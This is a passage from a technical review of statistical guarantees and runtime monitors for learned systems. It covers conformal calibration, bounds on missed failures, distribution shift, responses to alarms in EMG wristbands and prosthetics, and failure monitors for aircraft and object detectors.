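Second-moment coverage is a partial remedy. It requires the average of the squared error rates to be at most α², which penalises high error rates for individual users. Suppose α and the average error rate are both 5%, so the limit is 0.0025. If every user has a rate of 5%, the average square meets the limit exactly. If one user in 20 has a rate of 100% and the others have a rate of zero, the average square is 0.05, or 20 times the limit.

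An average error rate of 5% across users allows up to 20% of them to have error rates of 25% or more. Second-moment coverage at the same level lowers that limit to 4%.

The version of hierarchical conformal prediction that achieves this takes pairs of gestures from each calibration user and keeps the lower score in each pair. If a user's scores exceed the threshold with probability a, both scores in an independent pair exceed it with probability a². The maker can therefore control the average of a² by setting the threshold on these lower scores with α² in place of α. For α = 5%, α² is 0.25%, so the method needs at least 399 calibration users instead of 19.

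The proof covers repeated independent measurements of the same case. It applies to a wearer's gestures only if they are independent draws under unchanging conditions, and successive gestures usually are not.

How much the stricter method widens the ranges depends on the score. In a simulation with a 20% target error rate, some cases were much noisier than others. The ordinary method met the target on average, but the root mean square of its error rates was 33%. The stricter method lowered this to about 20%, but it made the ranges so wide that the average error fell to 10%. With a score that allowed for the different noise levels, the ordinary method already had a root mean square of about 20%, and the stricter method widened the ranges almost no further. A wristband maker might also gain more from a score that suits different people than from a stricter threshold.

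### Bounds on missed failures

Calibration on known gestures limits false alarms but not misses. To limit misses, the maker needs examples of what the detector should catch. Robotics researchers have limited misses this way, using examples of failures such as collisions or dropped objects.

Luo and colleagues calibrate a driver warning system on past dangerous situations. For each one, a simulator predicts how close another car will come. The system chooses a warning distance large enough to cover all but a small share of these situations, allowing for the sample size. To limit the miss rate to 5%, it needs more than 19 dangerous examples, and about 30 usually keep false alarms low too. The limit on misses holds even if the simulator is poor, but the system will then give many unnecessary warnings.

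They contrast this with certifying a fixed system by Hoeffding's inequality. Even if the system caught every dangerous example in the test, that would take about 600 of them to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of such cases. The comparison makes certification look harder than it is, because the exact bound for zero failures needs only 59 examples.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, define failure by human judgement, having a person watch simulated drone flights and stop any that look unsafe. The warning score is the distance from the drone's current state to the nearest recorded unsafe state, minus the distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger. To set the threshold, they compute the same score for each unsafe state with that state left out. This lets them use every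 failure for both the score and the threshold, which matters when failures are scarce.

In one test, 25 unsafe flights were enough to limit the miss rate to 20%. The original controller collided in 52% of flights, so at most 10.4% of flights should end in a collision without a warning. None of 50 new flights with the warning system collided. However, the proof counts a warning as successful even if it comes at the moment the person would have stopped the flight, so it does not guarantee enough time to react.

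Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, use PAC-Bayes theory to bound a failure predictor's errors. They derive separate bounds for misses and false alarms because a predictor can have a low total error and still miss every failure. In their simple example, 12.5% of runs fail, and the predictor with the lowest total error is right 87.5% of the time without ever giving a warning. The separate bounds also let a developer trade misses against false alarms.

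For a drone flying among randomly placed obstacles, the proven upper bound on the predictor's total error was 12.8%. The predictor was wrong in 10.1% of simulated flights and one of 15 real ones. When more obstacles were hidden behind the first ones, the bound was 15.4%, and the predictor was wrong in 12.5% of simulated flights and two of 15 real ones. In one grasping test, it was wrong in four of 30 real trials, or 13.3%, slightly above the bound of 13.0%. However, 30 trials are too few to show that the bound failed.

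The drone predictors missed none of the 11 real failures. With so few cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 24%, so the hardware tests add little to the evidence from simulation.

The PAC-Bayes bounds required 20,000 simulated environments for the drone, far more than the few dozen examples conformal methods use, but they hold with high probability for the particular predictor the developer trained. In a simple example from Farid and colleagues, conformal predictors met a 5% limit on average over calibration sets, but many individual predictors exceeded it.

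Some recent robot monitors limit only false alarms, because their developers calibrate them on successful runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) treat a whole run as one observation, since successive steps resemble each other. They limit the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) takes a similar approach but omits the small-sample correction, so its error level is approximate.

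A wristband maker could treat people in the same way, by recording the highest score each volunteer reaches during an hour of known gestures and setting a conformal threshold on these maximums. With at least 19 volunteers, this could limit a new user's chance of having any false alarm in a comparable hour to 5%. The higher threshold would make the band miss more unknown movements.

### When conditions change

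All of these bounds assume that new users and places come from the same distribution as the tested ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which describes a monitor for a two-armed robot, acknowledges that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the environment break this assumption in real use.

A simple inequality limits the damage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same result. For any loss between 0 and 1,

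risk in actual conditions ≤ risk in tested conditions + total variation distance

For example, suppose the band misreads 5% of gestures in tests, and 10% of real use happens in freezing weather, which the maker never tested. If the rest of real use matches the tests, the distance is at most 10%, so the error rate is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. Even if the band misread every gesture in the cold, the rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%.

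The same reasoning applies to a conformal warning system whose threshold is already fixed. Feldman and colleagues use a more general result, in which a distance d can raise the miss rate by up to about 2d − d². For d = 10%, that bound is 19 percentage points, compared with 10 from the simple inequality.

They also tested what happens when the mix of failures changes. Their drone could hit pillars in either half of a room. When all the recorded failures came from one half, the warning system missed more failures as flights in the other half became more common. When at least a quarter of the calibration flights had started in that other half, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target for every mix they tried. Recording some examples of each condition may therefore matter more than matching the exact proportions.

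If only the proportions of the conditions change, the maker can get a tighter result than the general inequality gives. Suppose 70% of the test gestures come from seated people and 30% from people walking, with error rates of 4% and 12%. The overall error rate is 6.4%. If real use is 40% seated and 60% walking, the distance between test and real use can be as large as 30%, so the general inequality allows an error rate of up to 36.4%. Applying the new proportions to the two error rates gives 8.8%. If the maker publishes the error rate for each condition, customers can do this calculation with their own proportions.

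The main problem with the inequality is that the distance is usually unknown, and data alone cannot give a useful upper limit on it. For example, if the tests and real use both draw from the same enormous list of possible sensor readings, the distance is 0. If the list is instead split at random, in a way the maker doesn't know, and the tests draw from one half and real use from the other, the distance is 1. The samples look the same in both cases unless they are large enough to contain repeated readings. A sixteen-channel band has so many possible readings that the maker would need roughly 10²⁹ samples to expect any repeats. As with the limits on learning to detect unknown inputs, the maker has to assume something about how signals can change.

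Data can show that the distance is large. If a classifier can distinguish test recordings from an equal number made in real use with 70% accuracy on new examples, the distance is at least about 40%. If the classifier fails, the distance may still be large, because another classifier might succeed. Unlabelled signals also can't show whether the same signal now belongs to a different gesture, as can happen after the band slides round the arm.

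For a single buyer with unusual signals, the distance can be close to 1, which makes the inequality useless even if the band reads every gesture correctly. The distance between buyers as a whole and the population the volunteers came from could still be small. Developers can test the error directly by applying the running-risk bounds used for monitoring to labelled gestures from actual use.

### What a developer may claim

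A defensible statement specifies the people, conditions and kind of error it covers. It applies only to one fixed version of the network, score and threshold. If an update changes any of these, the maker needs a new test, preferably with new people.

| Evidence | The developer may state | The developer may not state |
|---|---|---|
| None of 59 randomly chosen buyers had more than one false command an hour during a day of use | "With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of buyers would have more than one false command an hour on such a day." | "No buyer will have more than one false command an hour." |
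| The band read 95% of 30,000 gestures by 30 volunteers correctly | "The average accuracy for these 30 people was 95%", with a margin of error based on 30 people | "We know the accuracy for all buyers to within 0.3 points, because we tested 30,000 gestures." |
| A hierarchical conformal threshold from 99 randomly chosen users, with α = 5% | "On average over new users from this population, the band rejects at most 5% of known gestures." | "The band will reject at most 5% of your gestures." |
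| A conformal warning threshold from 50 recorded failures, with a 5% miss limit | "On average, the system misses at most 5% of failures from the same distribution as those recorded." | "The system catches 95% of failures, including kinds that we have never seen." |
| Tests with seated and walking users, but none in vehicles | "We measured these error rates for seated and walking users. We have not tested the band in vehicles." | "Our detector found nothing unusual in recordings from vehicles, so the error rate is the same there." |

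## What the system does after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the system responds in time and its response does less harm than the original prediction would have done.

Suppose a flagged command has a probability p of being wrong. Let W be the harm of carrying out a wrong command and R the harm of ignoring a correct one. Carrying out the command then costs pW on average and ignoring it costs (1 − p)R, so ignoring it is better when

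p > R/(W + R)

If skipping a song by mistake is as annoying as having to repeat a gesture, the band should ignore a command only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong command would do nine times as much harm as having to repeat a gesture, the band should ignore it when the chance of error is above 10%. A band could therefore use a stricter threshold for deleting a message than for pausing music.

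### Six possible responses

| Response | Information needed | Delay | Harm of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the input | Only the alarm | None, unless the wearer has to repeat a valid gesture | A lost command |
| Ask for confirmation | The proposed command and a reliable way to answer | One more action, perhaps a second or two | An unnecessary question |
| Request user calibration | Labelled gestures, and some sign that the wearer's signals are the cause | Up to several minutes | Wasted effort |
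| Adapt without labels | Many recent signals, mostly from known gestures | Minutes to days | A working model may get worse |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A controller that still works when the main one fails | Very little if it is already running | Fewer or slower commands |
| Stop | A safe state and a way to reach it | The time the machine takes to come to rest | An interrupted task, or an injury if stopping is dangerous |

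The right response also depends on the cause of the alarm. *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* (Shinde, Shete and Mehendale, 2026) treats rejection as only a cautious fallback when a sensor has moved, because the user still wants a particular command. A band whose electrodes have shifted could switch to a simpler controller that distinguishes only a relaxed hand from a tense one, which should depend less on the electrodes' exact position.

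Asking the wearer to confirm a command works only if the band can read the answer. If it misreads that person's pinches, a tap on a phone would be safer than a pinch. Another option is a wake gesture, a distinctive movement that turns control on before a command. *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations* (2024) found that wake gestures effectively eliminated accidental activations during everyday tasks. They could prevent mistakes such as a runner unintentionally answering a phone call, an example from *Big data in myoelectric control*. The drawback is that the wearer has to make an extra movement even when the detector would have raised no alarm.

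Stopping is not always safe either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding a hot object. Such a robot may need to put down its load or find a stable position before it stops.

### Rejecting uncertain muscle commands

Rejection suits prosthetic hands because a short pause is usually less trouble than a wrong movement, which the user has to undo before continuing. Robertson, Englehart and Scheme (*Effects of Confidence-Based Rejection on Usability and Error*, 2019) tested rejection with 24 able-bodied people, who steered a cursor with four hand and wrist movements. A classifier trained on each person's own recordings controlled the cursor, which stayed still whenever the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. Each person completed 48 trials without rejection and 48 at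 each of seven thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80.

Every threshold raised throughput, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, and the best results came between 0.60 and 0.75. At 0.80, many participants found the cursor sluggish or could not get it to start. Stricter thresholds still removed some errors, but rejections of correct movements increased much faster. Participants always did the trials without rejection first, so practice may explain part of the improvement over those trials. Practice is less likely to explain the differences between thresholds, because each person tried them in random order.

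Robertson and colleagues also separated errors they attributed to the classifier or to noise from users' own errors, such as overshooting the target. Throughput fell as classifier errors increased (correlation −0.39) but was almost unrelated to overshooting. Experienced users made as many errors as novices but still achieved higher throughput, so an error count alone is a poor measure of usability.

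Accuracy can be misleading because a method can raise it by rejecting difficult movements. *A Study on Rejecting Non-Target and Misclassified Motions* compared three rejection methods for a prosthetic hand controlled by touch sensors. The method with the highest accuracy on intended movements also rejected more than 30% of them.

Shinde and colleagues measured the delay that rejection adds. They recorded 13 people without amputations making three gestures, and tested their classifier on people left out of training. The software rejects windows with a confidence below 0.65, then takes a vote among five accepted windows. The prosthetic arm holds its position until it receives a new command.

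| | Classifier alone | With rejection and voting |
|---|---|---|
| Issued commands that were wrong | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| Windows rejected | 0% | 18.4% |
| Changes of command per second | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Median delay | 0.60 s | 1.95 s |

Voting accounts for most of the delay. Each window lasts 0.6 seconds and a new one starts every 0.4 seconds, so five windows take 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.2 seconds in the worst case, plus processing time. This delay may be acceptable for holding a cup but too long for catching one.

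Rejection also doesn't catch confident mistakes, and the classifier was wrong with a confidence of at least 0.65 on 7.4% of windows. If all these figures describe the same windows, the threshold rejected 12.4% of windows that were misclassified and 6.0% that were classified correctly. About two-thirds of the rejected windows were therefore wrong, so rejection is worthwhile unless losing a correct command is more than twice as harmful as carrying out a wrong one. About 9% of the accepted windows would still be wrong, and voting would account for the rest of the improvement.

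Confidence was less useful for unfamiliar inputs. Its AUROC was 84.2% for separating known gestures from rest, 78.4% for sensors moved by about 2 cm, and 74.1% for untrained movements.

### Adapting to a new wearer or activity

A band does not get better at recognising a new wearer's gestures by rejecting them. In *EMG-UP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) personalise a model using only unlabelled gestures from the new user. They first train the network to predict features of each signal played backwards from the signal played forwards, and vice versa. The network then labels the gestures, and they train it further on those it labelled with high confidence.

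On a dataset of 193 people, this adaptation raised accuracy for people outside the training group from 62.1% to 71.4%. The wearer doesn't have to label anything, but the model still misreads more than a quarter of gestures. Wang and colleagues do not state whether they tested the model on the same recordings it had adapted to. Doing so could make the improvement look larger than a wearer would experience later. They also leave real-time use to future work.

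The confidence filter clearly helped on a second dataset, with 27 people and 13 gestures. Training on the model's own confident labels raised accuracy from 60.2% to 69.4%, while training on all its labels raised it to only 66.2% because bad labels reduced the benefit. In the earlier two-day study of grasps, training on confident labels improved results for only two of ten people.

Adaptation can make a model worse by training it on wrong labels that pass the filter. Suppose a band classifies a buyer's pinches as fists with 90% confidence. The filter keeps these labels, and training on them makes the model more certain that the pinches are fists. The unfamiliarity score may then fall, making the detector less likely to flag the mistake. If the filter also keeps a fist label for reaching for a cup, the band learns to respond to that movement too. A maker can limit the damage by keeping the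 original model, testing each update on labelled gestures and restoring the original if accuracy falls.

Learning a new activity can also make the model forget an old one. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Open-World Gesture Recognition*, studied this with motion sensors on the wrists of 50 people, who made four gestures in 25 situations, such as walking, lying down and riding in a car. Ordinary fine-tuning on each new situation or group of users caused severe forgetting of earlier ones. They compared it with five continual-learning methods, which are designed to add knowledge while preserving what the model already knows:

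- Replay stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. It was the most accurate method for new situations, but it uses memory and keeps personal recordings on the device.
- PackNet reserves part of the network for each task and leaves that part unchanged afterwards. It forgets nothing, but eventually runs out of space.
- Learning without Forgetting trains the updated network to preserve what the old one had learned, without storing old data. Along with PackNet, it gave the most consistent results for new users.

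These methods need labelled gestures for every new task. They also require the current user or situation to be identified, because each has its own output layer in the model. Shen and colleagues suggest getting this information from other sensors or the user's identity. They tested the methods on recordings and did not study how a device would decide when to retrain, so a false alarm could still trigger an unnecessary update.

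### Resetting the threshold after an update

Updating the model changes its features and logits, so the old threshold may no longer give the same false-alarm rate. Two classifiers for the same kind of task can need very different thresholds. Robertson and colleagues found that thresholds from 0.60 to 0.75 worked best, but they cite earlier work with another classifier in which the best thresholds were 0.97 for able-bodied users and 0.90 for amputees.

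Correcting the probabilities has a similar effect. In Shinde and colleagues' study, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.7 percentage points before correction and 3.8 afterwards. After such a correction, a threshold of 0.65 can accept different windows even though the classifier is unchanged.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor robots by measuring the distance between the features of the current camera image and those of reference images. These distances depend on the encoder, so a new encoder needs new thresholds.

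The maker should therefore recompute the calibration scores with the updated model, using gestures that played no part in the update. This is harder for a personalised model, because a model adapted to one buyer may score the volunteers' gestures as more unusual than the buyer's. A threshold set from the volunteers' scores would then be too high and would miss unknown movements. The maker could adapt a separate copy of the model to each volunteer and use the scores from those copies, as in Mallick and colleagues' method, or collect new calibration gestures from the buyer.

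### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Camera systems have the same problem of finding a response that is better than the original prediction. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on the runway-finding system mentioned earlier:

1. The operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with the approach for which engineers designed the system. It uses position and motion data instead of the image.
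2. The training-distribution monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
3. The error monitor examines values from just before the network's output. It rejects a detection if these values fall outside the ranges seen in correct detections.

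Dario and colleagues argue that a monitor using the network's own features or outputs belongs in the third group, because its alarm could mean that the image is strange or that the network has made an error on an ordinary one. By this definition, softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores are error monitors, though most papers call them OOD detectors.

The researchers trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted a result as wrong if the network missed the runway, marked it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

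| Monitors | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Training distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Operating conditions and error | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

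*The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images. The last is calculated from them.*

Together, the monitors halved the number of undetected errors by rejecting 41% of all images. This removed 9.7 points of error, while rejecting the same share at random would have removed 8.2 on average. The pilot or another landing system would have to take over often, usually when the network was right. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that this rejection rate makes the system unsuitable for safety-critical use.

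The number of correct results rejected somewhat understates how well the first monitor works. If the aircraft is outside the approved approach, engineers may want to reject the network's answer even when it is correct.

On images altered with the heaviest noise, the network was wrong 81.6% of the time. The error monitor rejected only 6% of these wrong results, but 46% of the correct ones. It examines values from detected runways, so it may have had nothing to check when the noise hid the runway completely. The training-distribution monitor rejected every image with the heaviest noise and nearly every image with the mildest, although the network was still right on 68% of the images with the mildest noise.

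### Predicting when a detector misses people

A missed object is especially dangerous because the detector's output gives no sign of the error. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor, KGFP, that predicts whether an object detector has missed anyone in an image. One encoder combines the detector's internal features with those from DINO, a general image model trained without labels, and another uses DINO's features alone. Each encoder produces a vector of 64 numbers, and KGFP rejects the image if the two vectors point in sufficiently different directions.

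The researchers ran the detector on about 64,000 photographs, labelled each photograph by whether the detector had found every person, and used most of them to train the encoders. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, so meaningless features should normally cause an alarm.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of six unusual image types |
|---|---|---|---|
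| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, detector features | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| ViM, detector features | 65.5 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
| Failure classifier, DINO features | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| KGFP | **84.5** | **71.4** | **34.2** |

*Percentage of people detected in the images that each monitor accepted. Thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs.*

KGFP reduced misses greatly on ordinary photographs but much less on unusual images such as paintings, sketches and tattoos. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new visual domains as well, which contradicts the 34.2% in its results.

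The comparison with nearest-neighbour distance and ViM gives KGFP an advantage, because only KGFP was trained on examples of the detector's failures. An ordinary classifier trained on those examples with both sets of features reached 83.7%, so the angle between the lists added little. Training such a classifier on the detector's features alone would have shown how much DINO contributed, but Zimmermann and colleagues did not do this.

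The 5% false-alarm rate doesn't count correct alarms, which would also interrupt a vehicle or robot. The test photographs contained four people on average, and the detector missed more than a third of those people, so correct alarms could be frequent, and a system that stopped after each one might rarely move.

### When the monitor fails

A monitor that uses the same features as the main model can miss the same problems, because it cannot use details that the model has discarded. KGFP reduces this risk by adding a second image model, but both models use the same camera, so mud on the lens or a frozen image could cause errors in both.

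Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same failure 1% of the time, but if the monitors depend on the same features, that rate could be close to 10%. Developers should measure this overlap on recorded failures. They should also count the extra false alarms, since two independent monitors that each have a 5% false-alarm rate will together flag 9.75% of acceptable inputs.

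Alarms can also come too late. Suppose a robot arm moves at 0.5 metres per second towards a hand 0.6 metres away and takes 0.3 seconds to stop. It would reach the hand in 1.2 seconds, so the alarm must come within 0.9 seconds. A check on a single 0.6-second window could be fast enough, but a vote that takes 1.95 seconds would be too slow. KGFP adds delay by running a second large network. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some video frames to save computation, but the system then can't detect a danger that appears between checks until the next check.

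*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends giving every monitor a specified response, a deadline and a person or system responsible for acting. If a person has to take over, the alarm should describe the hazard and show how much time remains. It should also come early enough for that person to act, for example by pressing an emergency button.

Too many alarms can make people ignore all of them, especially when failures are rare and most alarms are false. People would probably stop wearing a wristband that requested calibration every hour. To avoid this, the wristband could combine repeated alarms into one request, limit how often it sends requests, and save urgent warnings for commands that could cause harm.

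Simple checks outside the learned model, such as the wristband's electrode-contact test, provide some protection against these failures. A force limit can restrain a robot arm regardless of what its camera shows. A watchdog timer can move a machine to a safe state if the monitor stops sending updates. The survey recommends keeping such protection on the machine itself, so that it still works when a network connection or remote service fails. Engineers also need to check whether apparently separate safeguards depend on the same power supply or the same incorrect sensor calibration.
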